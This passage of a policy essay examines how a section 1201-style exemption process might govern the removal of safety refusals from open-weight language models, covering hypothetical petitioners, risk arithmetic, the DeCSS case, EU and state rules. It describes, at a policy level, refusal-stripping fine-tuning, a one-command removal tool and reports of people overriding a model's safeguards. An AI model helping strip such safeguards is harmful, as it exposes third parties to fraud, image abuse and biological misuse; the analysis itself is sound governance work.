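| Noninfringing use | A lawful purpose | Petitioners |
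| Whether the ban is the obstacle | The same, including whether an unaltered model would do | Petitioners and developers |
| Availability of works for use | Availability of models that people can adapt | Petitioners |
| Nonprofit archiving, preservation and education | Nonprofit teaching, and keeping old models usable for study | Universities and libraries |
| Criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research | Independent testing of developers' claims | Researchers |
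| The market for works or their value | Added harm to other people | Often nobody |
| Any other appropriate factor | Competition, and the combined effect of several exemptions | The agency |

The market factor suits copyright because the party that would lose money is usually the one objecting. A film studio knows its sales and can hire a lawyer to oppose an exemption. If the exemption costs the studio more than expected, the studio can present the figures at the next review three years later. An exemption for modified models could injure people who have never heard of the model and so wouldn't know to object, and some of those injuries would be permanent.

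Keeping the market factor unchanged could even push the agency toward the wrong decision. If the programmer's unrestricted model became popular and drew customers to the developer's other products, the factor would favour him even if many people used the model for fraud. If the hospital's model replaced a summary-writing service that the developer sells, the factor would count against the hospital even though no patient had lost anything.

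Developers might also complain that altered models damage their reputations. NTIA told the Copyright Office in 2024 that reputational harm should not count in the section 1201 rulemaking, partly because people often want exemptions to criticise a work. The same should apply to models, since a laboratory's most useful finding may be one that embarrasses the developer.

### Victims who cannot take part

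A woman whose photograph someone will put through a modified image generator next year can't oppose an exemption today, because she doesn't know she will be a victim. Neither do people who might be infected in a biological attack. Charities and public health bodies could speak for some of them. Developers might not object, since they would suffer little of the harm.

An unopposed petition could still fail, because the petitioner would have the burden of proof. According to notes by Tushnet (2016), a speaker at the 2016 roundtable said that petitioners can lose even without opponents, and cited the Register's 2010 recommendation against an exemption for blind readers.

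Renewals would be more dangerous. If the agency copied streamlined renewal, it would readopt an exemption unless somebody brought new evidence against it, and victims who couldn't trace their injuries to an altered model would have no such evidence. NTIA described a similar weakness in the copyright process in 2024, warning that affected people may lack the knowledge or money to participate, so a need to oppose an exemption can go unaddressed, just like a need to obtain one.

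Congress could fund an advocate for third parties or require the agency to investigate on its own. The Copyright Office may already gather facts itself, and in 2010 its staff did some extra research on a disability exemption, but it gets most of its evidence from the parties. An agency reviewing petitions about modified models would need a duty to look for harm that no participant had reported.

### The laboratory

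NTIA has suggested writing each copyright exemption in three parts: the class of works, the people who may use it and the purposes it covers. The laboratory could follow that format:

> Language models with openly released weights, for use by anyone who keeps the altered weights secure, to test in good faith for dangerous or unintended behaviour and report the findings.

The purpose is lawful, and the new ban is clearly what stops researchers who already have the weights. They could prove the harm by listing published experiments that the ban would have prohibited, such as TamperBench. Such a list would be strong evidence under the U.S. Copyright Office's standard, which calls for "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts" and does not count mere inconvenience or isolated cases.

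Developers would probably be the main opponents. They could argue that they test their own models, or that they offer selected outsiders a version without refusals. This argument might succeed, as a similar one did against phone unlocking in 2012. The laboratory's best reply is that developers rarely publish such tests and should not choose who checks their work.

Biosecurity specialists might worry that someone would steal the altered weights or copy a published method. For most current models, either would add little danger, because thousands of models stripped of their safeguards are already public. The risk would be greater for a new model far more capable than those, and the agency could reasonably demand better security for it.

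The agency should grant this petition. It could borrow the requirements of good faith and a safe testing environment from the security research exemption, then add rules for storing the altered weights. These rules should concern how people handle the weights rather than where they work, so that capable amateurs could qualify.

Other researchers would need a way to check the results. If Congress made clear that hosting an altered model for this purpose did not count as supplying it, a second laboratory could test the model through a secure connection, as universities may do with text and data mining collections. Researchers could also publish their findings without revealing everything. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that the AI researchers whose papers it read in 2024 had limited the risk by shortening harmful answers or printing only a few examples.

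### The hospital

The hospital's petition needs a broader class:

A petition could request an exemption for anyone adapting a released language model to a lawful task, provided that any weakening of the model's safeguards is an unintended side effect and the user tests for it before putting the model into use.

A class limited to discharge summaries would force every profession to file its own petition. Congress anticipated this problem in 1998. A committee wrote, in a report quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office, that motion pictures might be a suitable class but Westerns would be too narrow. Under the broader wording, however, somebody who wants an unrestricted model could mix harmful examples into an ordinary training set and call the result a side effect.

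The hospital would file a comparison of how the original and adapted models perform on its own summaries and how they respond to harmful requests. It could also cite existing research on accidental damage to safety training.

Safety groups might oppose the petition. So might companies that sell medical software or charge for fine-tuning, which would have commercial reasons to want the ban enforced. In 2016 the CDT described the use of section 1201 to lock in customers and shut out competitors as perhaps the greatest public concern about the law. The companies would argue that the hospital could buy their products instead. The hospital might reply that it doesn't want patients' records to leave its own computers, but it would have to show that this was more than a preference.

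Measuring the side effect would also cause disputes. If the original model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and the adapted one refuses 74, the difference could easily be due to chance. The original safeguards may also be weak. The U.S. Copyright Office cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. It also noted that people disagree about what a model should refuse, so an agency that chose the test questions would be making policy.

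The agency should grant the exemption for models that stay inside an organisation. Outsiders would have little opportunity to misuse a drafting tool available only to hospital staff. If testing showed a clear loss of safeguards, the hospital would have to repair them or add a filter. It could publish the adapted weights only after restoring the safeguards, because the ban on supply would still apply.

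The agency should keep the test questions in a separate standard that it can revise at any time. People must file the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* even to change an exemption's wording, so questions written into an exemption could stay out of date for three years.

An exemption is still a clumsy answer to a problem that could affect almost anyone who fine-tunes a model. Congress would do better to ban only intentional weakening, so that the hospital wouldn't need an exemption. If Congress didn't do this, the agency could still say that trivial changes don't violate the ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the 2024 refusal a partial win because it provided similar clarity.

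### The programmer

The programmer asks for the most:

> Released language models, for use by anyone who removes their refusals in order to publish the altered weights for any lawful purpose.

Under an exact copy of section 1201, this petition would fail whatever the evidence, because the agency could not lift the ban on supply. Copyright petitioners have long complained about this limit. Higher-education groups, including the Association of American Universities (AAU 2016), proposed extending the rulemaking to the tool bans so that people could acquire the tools they need to use their exemptions. Testing the programmer's petition on its merits requires assuming that Congress adopted this proposal and let the agency permit publication.

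The programmer could point to millions of downloads of similar models. He could bring testimony from security testers, crime novelists, and historians who want help summarising extremist pamphlets. Many of them couldn't remove a model's refusals themselves. He would also argue that one more unrestricted model adds little danger when thousands are available. But if people can easily find such models, the ban is hardly preventing them from doing their work, which weakens his case.

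Police forces, child protection charities and biosecurity experts would probably oppose the petition. They could cite the 10a Labs count of malicious programs, despite its weaknesses. Their strongest evidence of actual harm concerns image generators, which the petition does not cover. They couldn't say how many crimes had depended on an altered text model.

Many copyright requests that were too broad to grant have succeeded once they were limited to particular users and purposes. Such limits wouldn't help the programmer, because he can't publish a file for novelists and keep it from fraudsters.

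The agency should refuse the petition as written. It could allow vetted organisations to share altered models with one another, which would help the security testers. It could also let people publish a text model if tests show that it is no more useful for serious crimes than the unrestricted models available on a fixed date. Without the fixed date, each approved model would raise the baseline for the next one.

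The refusal depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes the burden of production, the duty to come forward with evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In practice, petitioners bear both. Nobody in the programmer's case could show how much crime an unrestricted text model adds, so he loses. If his opponents had the burden of persuasion, he could publish on the same evidence. The laboratory could probably win under either rule.

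### Rare and very large harms

Suppose another petitioner wants to publish an altered model that is good at virology. Over three years this would bring $20 million in benefits. There is also a small chance that it would lead to an outbreak costing $10 billion. If B is the benefit, H is the harm and p is the probability that publication causes the harm, then publication is worthwhile on average when

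B > p × H, which is the same as p < B / H.

The break-even probability is B / H, which here is $20 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 500. At any higher probability, the expected cost exceeds the benefit.

Now suppose the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 100. The expected cost is $100 million, five times the benefit, so the agency should refuse. But if it asks only whether an outbreak is more likely than not, it will find a 99% chance that none occurs and approve the model. It would also approve at a risk of 49%, when the expected cost would be $4.9 billion.

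The more-likely-than-not rule works well enough for small harms. If the harm is no more than twice the benefit, the break-even probability is at least 50%, so any risk the rule ignores is worth taking. Lost film sales might fall within that limit, but the harm from an outbreak would exceed it.

An agency wouldn't have to make this mistake under Section 1201. The preponderance standard is a way of deciding facts, so an agency could find it more likely than not that the risk is about 1 in 100, then multiply that risk by the harm. It would go wrong if it applied the standard to the outbreak itself. The U.S. Copyright Office requires the adverse effects that petitioners predict to be probable, not merely possible, and rejects speculation. If an agency for models held opponents to the same rule, it would dismiss a 1% risk of disaster as speculative.

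The calculation should also use only the increase in risk that the exemption causes. If similar models are already public, the chance of an outbreak might be 1% without the exemption and 1.05% with it. That increase of 1 in 2,000 makes the expected cost $5 million, so the agency should approve the exemption. Two experts who agree about the total risk could still reach opposite decisions if they disagree about what attackers can already get.

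Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. A few companies might receive most of the $20 million while the public bore the risk of an outbreak. Congress might therefore want the expected benefit to exceed the expected cost by a wide margin.

### Benefits that nobody has shown yet

Putting the burden on petitioners can also block uses that are worth trying. A laboratory might want to alter a model's safeguards to search for an antiviral drug. If the project had a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $500 million and an expected harm of $5 million, its expected benefit would be $50 million, ten times the expected harm. But the search would probably fail, so the laboratory would lose if it had to prove that the benefit was more likely than not.

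Copyright petitioners face a version of this problem. A 1998 committee report quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office says exemptions should rest on predicted effects only in "extraordinary circumstances", with evidence that is "highly specific, strong and persuasive". The film professors who won their exemption in 2006 could describe courses they were already teaching. Someone with an entirely new use has no existing practice to describe, and a ban already in force would prevent her from starting one.

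One remedy would be a trial exemption for a few laboratories, which would have to report their results. To get it, a petitioner would need to show that the trial could credibly lead to a benefit and would itself pose little risk, but she wouldn't need to prove that it would succeed.

Congress could also vary the burden of persuasion according to the worst plausible outcome. Unresolved doubt would count against the petitioner if the altered model might help someone start an epidemic, but in her favour if the worst outcome were a chatbot giving rude answers. Deciding which rule applies to a model would take expert judgment, but the agency could decide once for a whole subject instead of in every petition.

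### Choosing an agency

The Copyright Office knows how to run this kind of proceeding but has no particular expertise in viruses or hacking. NTIA concluded in 2024 that, even for copyright, the process "may no longer be adequately tailored" to balance the interests of rights holders and users.

The Commerce Department has more relevant experience, since its testing centre, CAISI, has already examined open-weight models. But the department's handling of two closed models in 2026 shows what could go wrong if it also made the decisions.

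HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after reports that people could override Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't restrict access to US citizens only, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. The government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls four days later.

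The controls lasted eighteen days, while the ninth copyright rulemaking took almost seventeen months. Such speed could be valuable in an emergency. But Commerce acted through an order to one company, and outsiders could not question the evidence before the order took effect. Ten days earlier, the White House had set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. According to HSF Kramer, the government had still not published that system's procedures or standards by late June.

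It would be better to separate the work. CAISI could test the models, and health and law enforcement agencies could estimate the harms in their own fields. They should publish those estimates before the comment rounds begin. In 2015, the safety agencies' letters came after the hearings. A separate body could then weigh the evidence and give its reasons. If the president appointed its leaders, they would still face political pressure, as Mullin fears the Register would.

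Some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish. For example, the clearest proof that a biological safeguard matters might be the answers a model gives without it. The U.S. Copyright Office posts all public comments in its current proceeding on a government website, but an agency reviewing petitions about modified models would need a confidential file. Someone with permission to read that file would have to argue the petitioner's side.

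Even if the decision moved to a better-qualified agency, that agency would still be uncertain about the risk of an outbreak. Experts and experienced forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

The agency could, however, pay for research that reduced the uncertainty. The virology model has a benefit of $20 million and a possible harm of $10 billion. If the agency thinks the added risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2,000, the average risk is 0.525% and the expected harm is $52.5 million. That exceeds the benefit, so the agency should refuse.

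Suppose a $2 million study could show which figure is correct. If the risk were 1 in 100, the agency would still refuse. If it were 1 in 2,000, the agency would approve, for an expected net gain of $15 million. The two results are equally likely, so the study is worth $7.5 million on average, well above its price.

Real studies would give less definite answers, and some would be too dangerous to run. An agency can also fail to use cheaper ways of learning more. In 2024, after its hearings, the Copyright Office sent participants written questions about two classes, but not about AI research, which NTIA gave as an example of where such questions could have helped. An agency for models would need a research budget, staff who knew what to ask, and the authority to exempt the people running its studies from the ban.

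## Can a three-year cycle govern files that anyone can copy?

Someone who petitioned by the August 2026 deadline in the current copyright cycle can expect a decision in October 2027, fourteen months later. Any exemption granted then will last until October 2030. Someone who thought of a new use in September 2026 must wait for the next cycle, unless the U.S. Copyright Office accepts a late petition for good cause. An exemption from that next cycle will probably begin in October 2030, four years after the person first needed it.

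A restaurant that waits three years for a rule allowing it to repair its ice cream machine will probably still have the machine. AI models change much faster, and once people have copied a model's files, an agency can't recall the copies by changing a rule.

### Fourteen months of new models

*Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Seven came out in the fourteen months from July 2025 to August 2026: Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, gpt-oss, GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All but gpt-oss came from Chinese companies.

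That list is very selective. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists at least eleven open-weight models released between late May 2025 and late April 2026, or about one a month. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten main releases from three weeks in January and February.

Open models also stay close behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a broad index of abilities 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the best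 open model in that area. These figures compare public releases, and companies may have had stronger private models earlier.

If the gap stays at three or four months, people in October 2027 will be downloading models about as capable as the best closed models of mid-2027, which did not exist when petitioners filed. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. An ability that only the leading company could offer at the petition deadline might therefore run on home computers by the time the rule takes effect.

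The evidence would also go out of date. Opponents can submit evidence in the current cycle until February 2027, and an exemption would then rest on that record until October 2030, or longer if the Librarian renewed it. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone opposing a petition to alter such models could still have filed that result, but a similar discovery in April 2027 would normally come too late.

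Exempting a class of models would help with part of this problem because the exemption would cover new models on the day they appeared, whereas a list of named models would be out of date within months. The exemption for jailbreaking smartphones works this way and covers phones designed after the Librarian adopted it. But the agency would be permitting changes to models it had never seen. It could limit the class to models that score below a fixed level on published tests of dangerous abilities, so that a much more capable model would stay under the ban until someone made a case for exempting it.

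### Mistakes that outlast the rule

Suppose the agency grants an exemption in 2027 that lets a programmer publish an altered model, then learns in 2029 that people are using the model for fraud. The agency can let the exemption lapse in 2030. Nobody could then publish another model under that exemption, but existing copies would still work.

Other people would probably have made many of those copies. 10a Labs found that people repackaged each uncensored model an average of 2.4 times. People made about 1,800 repackaged copies of one maker's 192 models. An account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that further copies of its models remain elsewhere, but don't say how many.

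An altered model could outlast the exemption even if it never left its owner's computer. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that section 1201 targets breaking digital locks and "does not concern itself with the use of those materials after circumvention has occurred". Under a close copy of that law, a laboratory that lawfully removed a model's safeguards in 2029 could keep using the model in 2031, after the exemption had expired. Congress would need a separate rule if it wanted people to delete altered weights when an exemption ended.

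A mistaken refusal is easier to reverse, since the petitioner can return in the next cycle with better evidence. But the agency can't restore three years of missing research. Much of the research on language models now uses open ones. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of 2026 papers relying on a single model family used an open-weight one. Most of those researchers probably had no need to weaken safeguards, so a ban would affect a smaller share. For those it did affect, the delay could make the work nearly useless. A warning about a model's faults matters most while people are deciding whether to use the model, and by 2030 they would have moved on to others.

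This difference is a reason to be more cautious about publishing weights than about altering them in private. But a mistaken release won't necessarily do lasting damage, because an old model adds less danger as better ones appear. Suppose a release causes $10 million of harm in its first year, and the harm halves each year after that. The total is $20 million, of which $17.5 million falls in the first three years. Even if every copy vanished when the exemption expired, expiry would prevent only $2.5 million of the harm, so the agency would have to get the decision right at the start.

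Some dangers might not fade like this. Instructions for making a virus could be as useful to an attacker in ten years as they are now. An expiry date would offer little protection against a model that supplied such instructions.

### What happened to DeCSS

Soon after Congress passed section 1201, film studios faced a file they couldn't recall. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player program and extracted the keys it used to decrypt discs. Johansen was apparently trying to build a player for Linux computers. Their work led to DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from a DVD and let the user copy the film to a hard drive.

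Johansen posted the program on his website, and within months it was widely available online. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, added it to an article about the affair that November. Hundreds of sites, including his, posted it around that time. The studios sent many of them letters demanding that they remove it, and a number refused.

Eight studios sued Corley and others in January 2000 under the tool ban. Judge Lewis Kaplan quickly ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. They complied but kept linking to sites that had it, which they called "electronic civil disobedience". Corley also urged more people to post it. After a trial, Kaplan barred both posting and linking. The ban on linking applied only if those responsible for the link knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld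 the order in November 2001.

The studios had removed DeCSS from one prominent site and won a precedent they could use against others, but the program was still circulating, as Kaplan acknowledged when he issued the order. He hoped the order would discourage other people and encourage respect for copyright. It may have done so, but we can't tell from the case how much copying the order prevented. There was only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs.

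Kaplan also thought the law could act against the program itself instead of waiting for people to misuse it, because everyone who received DeCSS could pass on a perfect copy. Its spread was therefore potentially "exponential rather than linear". The same is true of model weights, and a stripped model is closer to a finished product because it needs only a computer that can run it, while DeCSS users still needed a disc to decrypt.

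The court's answer to Corley's free speech defence may be harder to apply to models. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but held that the ban targeted what DeCSS made a computer do, not what a reader might learn from it. This let the judges apply a less demanding test than they would to a law against particular ideas. DeCSS decrypts any film, whatever its subject, but lawmakers would object to a stripped model because of what people could learn from it. A judge might therefore see a ban on publishing one as a restriction on content.

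### Permission without the means

Film professors won permission to decrypt DVDs in 2006, but the exemption didn't let anyone supply them with a program for doing it, and few could write their own. The exemption probably worked partly because the ban on supplying such programs had failed to keep ones like DeCSS from circulating.

The *Corley* decision shows that the law separates the two activities so firmly that a user's lawful purpose does not protect the supplier. The defendants argued that people needed DeCSS to make fair use of films, for example by putting short excerpts in a student documentary. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit answered that the defendants weren't making fair use themselves, and that a student could film the screen with a camcorder.

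If the same split applied to models, ordinary fine-tuning programs would probably remain legal because most people use them for purposes other than removing refusals, though a supplier who advertised one for that purpose could still be liable. Distributing a program designed mainly to remove refusals would be illegal. One such program, Heretic, reduced the job to a single command in late 2025. By 10a Labs' count, the number of people and groups publishing uncensored models then rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 by early March 2026.

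Banning Heretic would therefore hinder many newcomers, as supporters of a tool ban would want, but it would also hinder people with an exemption. A university laboratory could write its own program but couldn't give it to another exempt laboratory. A small charity that wanted to check a developer's safety claims might be unable to start. Congress could reduce this problem by copying the permanent exception for encryption research, which lets researchers share tools with collaborators.

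The hospital that wants help with discharge summaries might have to hire a contractor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers in which 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising as a challenge of using open models, and 22% named a lack of specialised support. A hospital without software developers would presumably need more help. But a contractor who returned the model with weaker refusals would be supplying a weakened model, even if the hospital could lawfully have made the same changes itself. Congress addressed a similar gap in 2014, when it let phone owners have someone else unlock their phones.

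### Models and users abroad

Johansen was in Norway and was not a defendant in the New York case. An American ban on altering models would often face the same difficulty, because many of the people who build and alter the leading open models are in other countries.

Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones, according to Lambert and Brand. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. In August, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Mozilla reports that seven of those eight were Chinese. In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese leader on Raschka's measure.

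An American hospital that fine-tuned a Chinese model would still be subject to the ban, because the ban would apply to the fine-tuning. But someone in another country could remove the same model's safeguards and post the result without breaking American law, and an American could then download it. Section 1201 forbids importing circumvention tools. If Congress copied that rule, judges would have to decide whether a download counts as an import, and the government could hardly pursue everyone who downloaded the model.

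Such a ban could hurt American researchers more than the people it was meant to stop. Researchers who obeyed the law would have to give up experiments that laboratories abroad could continue, and criminals would use copies made elsewhere. Researchers also could not easily avoid the problem by working only with American models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight use it recorded among papers that used a single family of models.

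The government could try to keep Chinese models out of the country altogether. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described an argument about this in Silicon Valley in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of a ban. The Commerce Department had also looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off Americans' access to their technology without a licence. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning these models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

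### What partial enforcement can do

A law can reduce harm without reaching everyone who breaks it. Most people get their models from a few convenient sites, and some of the companies that run those sites would obey an American court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal by sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

The evidence on uncensored models partly supports this. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face. Of the programs that used or recommended uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of new programs began rising quickly as Ollama matured, months before Heretic increased the supply of models. Convenience may therefore affect use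 more than the number of models does. If so, removing uncensored models from the places where they are easiest to find would reduce their use.

But new accounts could replace the three large ones, since much of their work is automated. Uncensored models are only 6% of what one of the three publishes, so closing that account would mostly affect people looking for ordinary models. Users could also move to sites the researchers did not search, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

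Courts can act against businesses more easily than against anonymous accounts. Venice.ai, for example, sells access to uncensored models and commissioned one from a well-known maker. A court with authority over such a company could order it to stop, but the court could do much less about the 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model that other people had put on Hugging Face.

Partial enforcement through takedowns works much better against image abuse than against rare disasters. Suppose takedowns made nine out of ten people who wanted a stripped image generator give up. Sexual images of real people made without their consent might fall by something like 90%, because the total depends on how many people take part. A biological attack might need only one capable group, which would be the least likely to give up after a failed search.

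### Moving faster

Congress could design a shorter cycle for models. But holding the full proceeding every year would triple the work for participants, from the 500 to 600 hours Tushnet estimates for a single cycle to 1,500 to 1,800 hours over three years. Trade associations could manage this more easily than law school clinics. Opponents would also get more chances to challenge each exemption, as manufacturers have done with medical device repair. A hospital that relied on an altered model would never be sure of keeping its permission for more than a year.

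The present procedure takes fourteen months, too long for an annual cycle. According to the dates on the U.S. Copyright Office's page, fifteen weeks separate the petition deadline from the first comments, and another fifteen pass before replies are due. Hearings, consultation and writing the decision take the remaining seven months. An agency that kept the comment periods but finished the rest in two months could decide a petition in about nine months. It would need more staff, and it would have to consult other agencies while comments were still arriving.

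It could also accept new petitions at any time while letting each exemption run for three years. Researchers would not have to wait for a deadline, and people who already had an exemption would not have to defend it more often. The extra work would fall mainly on groups that oppose many petitions, because they would have to watch for new ones all year.

An emergency power to suspend an exemption would help if a new model proved far more dangerous than expected. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off because it ran on the company's own servers. But suspending an exemption for open weights would stop only further changes and releases, and only by people who obeyed. The agency would not know whom to notify, since anyone who fits an exemption's description may use it without registering. A laboratory that missed the announcement could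 break the law by continuing an experiment that had been legal the day before.

The agency could reduce that risk by stopping publication at once but giving people a few weeks to finish or secure private work. The suspension should also end after perhaps 90 days unless the agency has published its evidence and heard from those affected. Without that limit, an official could use the emergency power to cancel an exemption that opponents had failed to defeat in the ordinary proceeding.

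## How do other ways of governing modified models compare?

An exemption process requires a ban, but the AI rules in force in late 2026 mostly do not ban changing released weights. People may alter a model unless a specific law or licence forbids it, and the heaviest duties fall on the companies that build the largest models.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three options for a government worried about modification. It can regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to guard against harmful changes, or write no new rules and rely on guidance and existing liability law. The European Union has very cautiously tried the first option.

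### A third of the original training

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

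Developers measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a computer performs. For language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose someone removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through the set ten times. Training on those 5 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one millionth of the threshold.

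A larger model would give the same result, because the number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens. Even the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models are about 0.006% of that. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models.

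If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original is one of the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it is not. For the imaginary model, this lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still more than 100,000 times what the safety removal used.

The rule's main attraction is that it does not affect hospitals and most other users. But it sorts modifications by size, which has little to do with danger. A university that retrained the model on 6 trillion tokens of minority-language text would become a provider even if it strengthened the model's refusals, while the person who removed them would not. The Commission concedes that computing power is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it expects few modifications to qualify for now.

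The Commission could still treat a modifier as a provider below the one-third mark, because that figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Stripping the safeguards from such a model might greatly change its systemic risk while using almost no computing. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

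A modifier who does become a provider usually has to document only the change and the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. Someone who alters a model privately for research is probably outside these rules, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

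The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office still prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

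In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans. The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule since.

### Duties on the original developer

California's legislature first tried to make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly's analysis, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A model fine-tuned with less was a derivative of the original, and the bill required the original developer to take precautions against catastrophic harm from derivatives too.

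California's SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible when someone cheaply removed a model's safeguards, which would have closed the gap that the European rule leaves open. But a company that publishes weights can't control what strangers do with them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative.

The result was SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly's staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for developers of the most powerful models: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB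 53* explains that catastrophic risk includes the risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning. A hobbyist who removes the safeguards from such a model would therefore have a model over the limit, but she would not count as a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much computing power she herself used or plans to use. She is also unlikely to meet the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large frontier developers.

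New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it has two tiers of duties, and large developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them. Amendments in March 2026 gave the law the same revenue threshold as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could address modification without a new statute.

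Both states require disclosure but let developers release models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Disclosure could still help if developers had to test their models by fine-tuning them for harm and publish the results, which they seldom do now. The revenue and computing thresholds might also miss some important open models. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day need their own legislation. The best open-weight models have been a few months behind the frontier all year.

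The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

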